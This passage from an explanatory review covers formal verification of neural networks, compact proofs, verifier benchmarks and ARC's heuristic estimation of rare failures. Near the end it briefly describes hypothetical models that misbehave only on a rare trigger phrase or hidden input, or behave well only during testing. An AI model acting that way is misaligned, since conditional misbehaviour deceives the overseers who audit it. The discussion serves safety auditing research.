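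error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error from this layer.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 10 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100, even if no layer added its own error.

Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof needs little computation if each neuron responds mainly to one feature at a time, because it can then treat the features separately. In ordinary crosscoders for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80 percent but increased the reconstruction error by 20 percent.

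The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The formula for interactions covers only MLP layers, and the treatment of attention is preliminary. Gross had told Filan in 2025 to expect vacuous bounds unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. No published compact proof appears to give a useful bound for a complete language model.

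### Is a tight bound a fair measure of understanding?

A tight bound from a short proof is hard to get by accident, and it can be better than patching at separating correct interpretations from wrong ones. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset interpretation with experiments that altered the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a model for which that interpretation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. The proof attempt was a stricter test because the interpretation had to account for every step from input to output.

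A loose bound is harder to interpret, because a bound depends on mathematical skill as well as on understanding the network. The mean-plus-difference trick doubled the proved accuracy of the Max-of-4 models without changing the researchers' understanding of the mechanism. With a cruder method of bounding the remainder, the low-rank attention proof reached only 0.284 instead of 0.675. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own comparison. They describe a vacuous bound as weak evidence against an explanation and say that their coset proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. They also designed the proofs for both their own interpretation and its rival.

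Gross and colleagues reply that difficulties in proving are difficulties in understanding. Gross told Filan that an explanation has to cover both how an ideal version of the network gets the right answer and why the actual network behaves approximately like the ideal one. On this view, someone who cannot say why the noise stays small has not finished explaining the network. The reply is convincing for the 45 group networks with missing structure, where the loose bounds revealed a real gap. It is weaker for noise that has no pattern, because if no short reason exists, an explanation scores worse for leaving out something nobody could supply.

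Proof length is also only one measure of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but they distinguish three other measures: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. A crosscoder can have more features than the model has dimensions and still shorten the proof, if only a few features are active on each input. A short proof may therefore depend on an explanation too long for anyone to read.

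## Why do the bounds loosen and the computations grow with model size?

The informative bounds in the earlier sections cover small networks, single layers or very small regions. Two obstacles keep researchers from extending them to large models. First, for many questions about neural networks, every known method that always reaches an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Second, methods fast enough for large networks compute bounds that tend to move further from the true values with every layer. The obstacles are related, because a fast method whose bounds were always tight enough to settle a claim would also solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

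### Questions that are hard in principle

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. If any NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, then so could every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling problems and logic puzzles.

The difficulty arises because a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has variables that are either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron per condition, the outputs sum to zero exactly when every condition holds.

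Because a verifier lets each input range from 0 to 1, the network also needs a penalty for values in between. It can use x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. Proving that the two totals are never both zero is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations to rule out.

Finding a smallest explanation requires a search as well as verification. Even with a perfect, instant verifier, someone looking for a sufficient reason of 10 pixels in a 784-pixel image would have about 2 × 10^22 candidate sets to search. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises what earlier researchers, beginning with Pablo Barceló and colleagues in 2020, proved about such searches. In the table, Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that complexity theorists believe is harder than NP.

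| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | polynomial time | one NP-hard check per feature |
| Subset-minimal set that keeps the prediction with a chosen probability | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Circuit discovery searches over sets of components and checks each candidate, and Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that many versions of this problem are also intractable.

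Amir and colleagues showed in 2024 that restricting an explanation to realistic inputs can make it harder to compute. Suppose a second network classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and the model outputs the first feature of its input. Proving that the prediction cannot change on realistic inputs requires proving that the second network classifies every input with a different first feature as unrealistic. This is a full verification problem for the second network, even though the model is trivial.

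#### When a weaker guarantee is harder to find

The last row of the table shows that a guarantee that allows some exceptions can be harder to obtain than one that allows none. The small network from earlier sections shows why. Fixing x1 at 0.2 lowers the share of positive inputs from 71.9 to 70 percent, and then fixing x2 at 0.9 raises it to 100. If the required probability is 71 percent, the empty set qualifies, {x1} does not, and {x1, x2} does. A set that fails may therefore contain a smaller set that qualifies, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal explanation.

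Bassan and colleagues found that this problem does not arise for global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over all its inputs instead of one prediction. The score for a set of features is the probability that the model's prediction for a random input matches its prediction for a second random input with the same values for those features. In the small network, the score is 59.6 percent with no features, 60.4 with x1, 94.8 with x2, and 100 with both. Adding a feature never lowers this score, so deletion works for global explanations.

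If a fixed dataset stands in for the full range of inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal global explanation, even for a neural network. A fast algorithm can also find one within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. Bassan and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant factor for explanations of single predictions. But the guarantee for a global explanation covers only an average over the dataset, not the reason for any single prediction.

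#### What worst-case hardness does not rule out

These theorems concern the hardest cases, but many practical cases are easier. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, the verification competition from the first section, consists of 100 random logic puzzles encoded as ReLU networks. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, and half have no solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four verifiers solved all 100 instances.

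The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they still allow methods that are fast and sound and sometimes fail to decide. They don't imply that the bounds from such methods must be loose on any particular network, and nobody has proved that trained networks are among the hard cases. How well a verifier does on a particular language model depends on how much accuracy it loses at each step.

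### Where the slack comes from

Bound propagation loses accuracy when it treats quantities that depend on the same input as independent. In the small network, it allowed h1 to be 0 while h2 was 1, which no input can produce. Multiplication makes this problem worse. Suppose q = 1 + e and k = 1 − e, where e lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − e², which stays between 0.75 and 1. A verifier that uses only the separate ranges of q and k, each from 0.5 to 1.5, can only bound the product between 0.25 and 2.25.

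Attention scores are sums of such products, so Zhang and colleagues keep them as polynomials. At the first layer of a toy model, this raised the share of attention patterns they could certify by an average of about 28 percentage points over linear bounds.

Multiplying two expressions with 1,000 terms each can produce a million terms, and the next layer multiplies again. To limit this growth, Zhang and colleagues kept the largest terms and combined the rest into an error interval. For the deeper certificates on GPT-2 medium, they described how 8,192 input values affect each token, but kept only the 128 most important values separate.

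Softmax adds a different kind of slack. With two tokens, the first token's attention weight is

exp(a1) / (exp(a1) + exp(a2)),

where a1 and a2 are the scores. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the top and bottom of the fraction separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. Rewriting the fraction as 1 / (1 + exp(a2 − a1)) removes the slack in this example, but the verifier still has to enclose the curved exponential between simpler functions.

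LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the bounds allow the standard deviation to be close to zero, the bounds on the result can become very large. But the squares of the normalised entries add up to d, the number of entries. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size, before the layer's own scaling. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, this limit is about 27.7, while a typical entry is about 1. The limit keeps the bounds from growing indefinitely, but bounds that reach it barely narrow down an entry's value.

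Loose bounds in one layer also cause more approximation in the next. If the bounds on a ReLU's input show whether it is positive or negative, the verifier can treat that neuron exactly. Otherwise it has to approximate, and the approximation gets worse as the gap between the bounds gets wider.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. For example, z equals ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t for any t. A verifier can follow z exactly if the network computes it directly, but if the network uses the longer expression and t lies inside the range of z, the verifier has to approximate both ReLUs. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses a similar principle to create hard test problems. It rewrites a network so that its function stays the same but more of its neurons have an undecided sign.

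### How errors grow with depth

Suppose each layer at most doubles the error it receives and adds at most 0.01 of new error. After n layers, the bound is 0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1), which is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty. The real error may be far smaller, because a layer that doubles some errors can shrink others, and errors of opposite sign cancel. If each layer left existing errors the same size and added an error of 0.01 with a random sign, the total after twenty layers would typically be about 0.045. The same kind of compounding made some of the bounds for the Max-of-4 models too loose to be useful.

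Small improvements to the bound for each layer also compound. If the verifier could prove that each layer multiplies an error by at most 1.5 instead of 2, the bound after twenty layers would fall from about 10,500 to about 66. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind. Its bounds for transformers were tighter than those of the previous best method, and the advantage grew with the number of layers. One of its methods blends linear bounds from earlier research, using adjustable settings.

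Memory is a separate constraint. A linear bound needs a coefficient for every pair of neuron and input. For a layer with 10,000 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the lower and upper bounds together take up 800 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard verifiers need these coefficients to fit on a single graphics processor. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to divide the memory use among several processors. This allows larger networks to fit but doesn't tighten the bounds.

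### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP grew from seven ranked verifiers and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the problems in the main track, but almost a third of these problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Excluding those, it settled 91 percent. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

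| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
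| VGG16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The networks for road images are large but have only five inputs, and in some of the VGG16 problems only one pixel can change. The drone controller has just 275 parameters, yet PyRAT, which came third overall, proved none of the 68 true claims about it. The transformers were hard even though their designers had replaced LayerNorm with a simpler operation. The benchmarks are also not random samples, because the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks removed problems that basic linear bounds could prove.

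A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall in the competition. The designers acknowledge that false proofs would probably go unnoticed, because they had removed most problems with known counterexamples. ACT's answers may be right, but on other benchmarks it gave a wrong answer or failed to provide a counterexample ten times.

The largest language models are far bigger than this. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish parameter counts, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 13 million times as many as the largest transformer in the benchmark. Inputs are longer too. The GPT-2 medium inputs that Zhang and colleagues certified were eight tokens long. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens has about a million times as many pairs.

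### Would better methods or simpler models help?

Splitting a problem into cases is the most general remedy for loose bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, searched for counterexamples and computed linear bounds but never split a problem. It proved 544 claims, a little over a quarter as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. Much of that difference probably comes from splitting, although α,β-CROWN also tightens bounds in other ways.

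Splitting input ranges takes steeply more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives more than 10^924. Splitting on neurons avoids dividing every input's range, but it can also require exponentially many cases.

Another option is to train networks so that proofs about them are easier. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. In the table, "proved accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the prediction.

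| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With the smaller pixel change, widening the network improved its accuracy but lowered its proved accuracy and more than doubled the share of timeouts. The verifier reached a verdict more easily on networks trained to withstand the larger change, but those networks misclassified more than 40% of ordinary images. A language model that lost this much performance would be of little use, even if its explanations were provably faithful.

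Simpler architectures can make networks easier to verify without much extra computation. Two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions by taking minimums and maximums, have their own fast verification algorithms. General verifiers also do well on them. Five solved all 32 problems in a benchmark of these networks, which had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

But an operation that takes little compute to run can still be hard to verify. In binary neural networks, many weights and activations can only be +1 or −1. On a benchmark of 45 traffic-sign problems for such networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, and no verifier proved any claim.

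#### Proving one block at a time

In Ladner and Althoff's block-by-block plan, the number of proofs grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. However, each box keeps a separate range for every entry and discards the relationships between entries, so the bounds loosen further at every block boundary.

In the doubling example, this plan needs boxes that double in width at each block, because every block can double an error. If training reduced the factor from 2 to 1, the bound after twenty blocks would be only 0.2, and with a factor of one half it would never exceed 0.02. A factor well below 1 is difficult to achieve in a transformer, because each block adds its update to the residual stream and so passes the existing error along. Unless the verifier can prove that the update cancels part of that error, the factor is at least 1.

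Ladner and Althoff expect improvements to help later blocks too, because a tighter bound on one block's output allows a smaller box for the next.

### Do AI-written proofs help?

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing formal proofs. For large programs, this work used to take people years. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

Researchers who verify neural networks already use AI. Ladner and Althoff used it to formalise their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two researchers had Claude write the code for Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months. Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner and gave no wrong answers.

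These tools reduce the work of proving a theorem or building a verifier, but they do not by themselves tighten a bound. A Lean proof can establish that a verifier's method is sound, but if the method gives an error bound of 50 for an autoencoder, the bound is still 50. Software is also easier to prove things about than a trained network, because programmers usually have reasons to expect their code to work, and a proof can follow those reasons. A network's weights come from training, and there may be no short reason why its small errors stay small.

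Some true claims about ReLU networks probably have only extremely long proofs, which limits any prover, human or AI. If every true claim about these networks had a short proof, then every logic puzzle with no solution would also have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that all such puzzles do.

AI could still tighten bounds by finding better methods, like the mean-plus-difference trick that doubled the accuracy researchers could prove for the Max-of-4 models. It could also design better rules for bounding operations such as softmax. Experts still mostly work out these rules by hand, but *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explores designing them automatically.

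### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Different processors and software add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

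Rounding affects proofs in two ways. A verifier's own calculations can round a bound in the wrong direction, which would make the proof unsound. The verifier can prevent this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though this slows it down. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors. The deployed network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

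VNN-COMP's organisers had to deal with both problems when they judged counterexamples. In earlier years, they allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Suppose a network outputs its input, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 1 for inputs up to 1. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.00001 would count as a counterexample. The organisers could then accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same claim.

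Since 2026, inputs have had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the outputs with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses the condition by at most 0.0001 earns full points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference computation also rounds and the results in borderline cases can still depend on the software.

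Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is unlikely to matter for the circuits of Hadad and colleagues, which have output tolerances of 2 or 5. It matters more when two possible answers have nearly equal scores or when the arithmetic is less precise. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, where a single rounding can change a value by up to 0.4 percent. These errors can grow as they pass through the layers, so a certificate for the deployed model has to include them in its tolerance.

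## Can estimates that reason from the weights replace proofs?

A proof about a network must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained, as pessimal ablation does. For an attention score in the Max-of-4 models, the worst case was roughly 181 times larger than the typical one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to work with the typical case instead. Its researchers calculate a network's behaviour from the weights and assume that unexplained parts are unrelated until someone shows otherwise. They call this a heuristic argument, and its result a mechanistic estimate.

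### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a default rule. For two quantities X and Y with no known relationship, the estimate is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average. Anyone who finds a relationship can then revise the estimate.

For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold for about one x in 191. They are related, mainly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other known corrections partly offset this, so the final estimate is about 30 percent higher than the first. Assuming no relation also gives one in 191 for x and x + 1, but the right answer there is zero because one of the two is always even, and the calculation contains no sign of this error.

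In the small network from earlier sections, with inputs spread evenly over the unit square, h1 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1/6, and h2 has an average of 1/6 and a variance of 1/18. Treating the two neurons as unrelated gives y = h1 − h2 an average of 5/6 and a variance of 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. Both results are exact because h1 and h2 happen to be uncorrelated, even though they share their inputs. If y followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the network would predict "positive" on 76 percent of the square. The true share is 71.9 percent, and the proof using h2's worst value established only 12.5 percent. But the normal curve also puts about 4 percent of the inputs below y = 0, although y is never negative.

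### What should a good estimator satisfy?

A heuristic estimator would take a quantity and a list of arguments about it and return a best guess, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and a proof and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues list six properties the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate. It should also respect proofs, so given the earlier proof that y is never negative, it should lower its estimate from 4 percent to zero. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

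*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it already has. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Working out that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5. Working out all 20 digits brings it to the true value, 78.

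Before anyone calculates the first digit, the best guess of the revised estimate should be 90. If it were 92, the estimator should have returned 92 to begin with. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of Π. The requirement is then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

This requirement is modeled on the law of iterated expectations from probability theory. A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that an estimate's error be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, a simple correction would improve the first estimate.

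These requirements are hard to use as tests, because an estimator could pass the first one by treating questions about its own output as a special case. A more concrete requirement is that errors average to zero over a range of problems. But the 2024 paper proves that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard even for products of correlated normal variables. None of the requirements ensures that a new argument improves the estimate. For example, the first digit moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from 78.

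### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for neural networks summarises the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order describe departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

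1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no error.
3. At each nonlinear function, substitute a polynomial that fits it well near the current average, and use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the result. Drop everything above a chosen order K.
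4. Continue to the last layer and return the estimated average of the output.

Suppose the small network receives two independent standard normal inputs and passes y through one more ReLU. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each have average 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0. After the first ReLUs, h1 and h2 each have average 0.564 and variance 0.682, so y has average 0 and variance 1.363. Treating y as normal gives an estimate of 0.466 for the average of ReLU(y). The true average is lower, at 0.399, because y is not normal and equals zero on a quarter of the inputs. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442.

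Networks with two neurons per layer are a hard case for this method. In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many weakly related values, so the sum is close to normally distributed.

### Can an estimate match sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) measures its estimators against the simplest alternative, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman, proposes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same computation. The estimator may also use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the list of weights.

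"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but an example shows the idea. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a first analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument linking the tested inputs to the others.

Neyman argues that such a cautious method can keep up with sampling because any gap too large for chance must have a reason, which an explanation can supply. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The reason may be that two parts of the circuit share an input. For example, the condition "(a and b) and (b and c)" holds for 1/8 of inputs, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16. Or the output may depend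 on only ten of the bits, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

ARC's researchers have since extended the conjecture from simple sampling to any estimation procedure, provided the estimator has a record of how training produced the weights. If the extended conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play a game.

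These explanations are meant for an algorithm. According to *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as long as the network and just as hard for a person to read. If the approach succeeds, an auditor would get a number, such as a failure rate, but not necessarily an understandable account of the mechanism.

### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that cumulant propagation is more efficient than sampling in one setting. The task is to estimate the average of each output of an MLP over standard normal inputs, given the MLP's weights. The MLP has n neurons in every layer, and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n.

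For a network of width n, sampling takes a number of operations proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The theorem states that a version of cumulant propagation needs only about n/ε² operations, so its advantage grows in proportion to n. The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and an ε² no larger than about 1/n². The theorem bounds the average error over random draws of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee a small error for any particular network.

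The proof depends on a separate, more exact calculation for cumulants that include the same neuron more than once. In a network of width n, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so the terms that the method drops are small. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the more exact calculation and a related refinement, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

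They tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they became less efficient than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

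ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to improve on these results for deeper random networks. AIcrowd says the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. One contestant, skye_nygaard, ran each network on a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling (*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, 2026). The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). In that phase, the one-person team 504aldo reported reaching about tenth place with third-order cumulants (*Everything we tried*). Running a network on well-chosen inputs can therefore be a stronger alternative to estimating from its weights than random sampling is, although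 the two entries were tested on different networks.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling is least useful for failures that never appear in the sample. A million runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A system that answers a billion queries a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Low-probability estimation is meant to quantify such rates.

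Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often the test succeeds. They allowed enough computation for 5,695 sample runs. If the true probability were about 1 in 570,000, that many runs would usually produce no successes. At that probability, the typical error of cumulant propagation was less than 30 percent of the true value. It remained the best of the methods they compared until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

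Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier studied the problem in small trained language models, where the rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They tested two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but both beat plain sampling, as Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

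A search for inputs that cause misbehaviour can fail when those inputs are hard to find. *Competing with sampling* describes a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of a certain very large number, so a search would have to factor the number to trigger the misbehaviour. An estimate based on the weights might detect the misbehaviour without finding the factors, though nobody has demonstrated this.

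ARC hopes eventually to train models against such estimates, so that training penalises failures that have never occurred. In a first test, Wu and colleagues used only estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### What happens after training?

The theorem and most of these experiments concern untrained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the method drops these. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests giving the estimator advice about which of them to keep and updating this advice at every training step. ARC has not yet worked out how to do this.

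Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have studied very small trained networks by hand. Their *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks they studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
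| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The smallest network is linear within each of six regions, so the researchers could check the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so they could not do this for the largest network. In that network, they found some neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one entry left out. They understood these neurons well enough to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99 percent accuracy. But they could not explain most of the other neurons or work out how much their approximations affected the accuracy.

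ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by counting, in bits, the coincidences it leaves unexplained. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits. Comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4 bits, and two near-exact matches in the other regions add 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to select for, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

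No published estimate appears to have matched sampling on the 432-parameter network since then. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called this target surprisingly difficult for models of this size. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure. Proofs have got further on trained networks. The cubic proof for the Max-of-4 models proved an accuracy of 95 percent, but the verifiers and compact proofs that work on such models also fail on large ones.

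### Hidden correlations

An estimate can remain informative where a proof becomes vacuous, because it doesn't add up worst cases. But it has no counterpart to a proof's soundness. Guarantees from random sampling, such as smoothing certificates, can also be wrong, but the chance of that is known in advance, whereas nobody can state the chance that a heuristic argument has missed something.

*Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to measure directly by sampling. But if the same rare phrase in a prompt triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. Safety analysts particularly worry about this kind of case because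 a model that had learned to misbehave only under certain conditions would have parts that act together under those conditions.

Winer accepts that heuristic arguments can fail badly, but argues that every failure has a reason, which can be supplied as a further argument. For example, noting that either x or x + 1 is even corrects the estimate of how often both are prime. ARC plans to collect such reasons during training, as structure enters the weights. It also offers this plan as an answer to a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid a mechanism in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of training might still show how the mechanism arose.

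The proponents also argue that mechanistic estimators have an advantage over testing because they never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. A model therefore cannot get a low estimated failure rate just by behaving well during tests.

This last point is persuasive as a criticism of sampling, but the reply about missing reasons is weaker. It implies only that a correction exists, and an analyst with an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ cannot tell whether a correction is missing. A false explanation could make the estimate wrong in ARC's scheme, because the estimator does not have to check it, whereas a false interpretation in the compact proofs for group networks could only loosen the bound. Neyman considers this acceptable because the estimator would be accurate on average over the randomness of training, but its estimate could still be far off for the one model that a company deploys.

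Finding the explanations may be the harder problem. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a search with limited computation has to decide which parts of a model are worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to do this. A 2026 reply on ARC's behalf says that ARC's newer plan, a family of estimators with different computing budgets, no longer needs a method for deciding this.

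Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

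## Which safety claims could a verified explanation support?

A certificate can establish a mathematical property of a network, such as that two outputs differ by at most δ for every vector in some set. People responsible for an AI system want different claims, such as that a lender's model does not discriminate or that a chatbot has no hidden trigger. To support such a claim with a proof, someone has to turn it into a formal statement, choose a domain that covers the inputs the system will meet, and find a method that can handle the computation.

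The table lists six claims in rough order of difficulty, where f(x) is the system's output on the input x.

| Claim | Formal statement | Domain it needs | Can existing methods prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected attribute, such as sex, cannot change this decision | f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in that attribute | Every value of the attribute, with the applicant's other features fixed | Yes |
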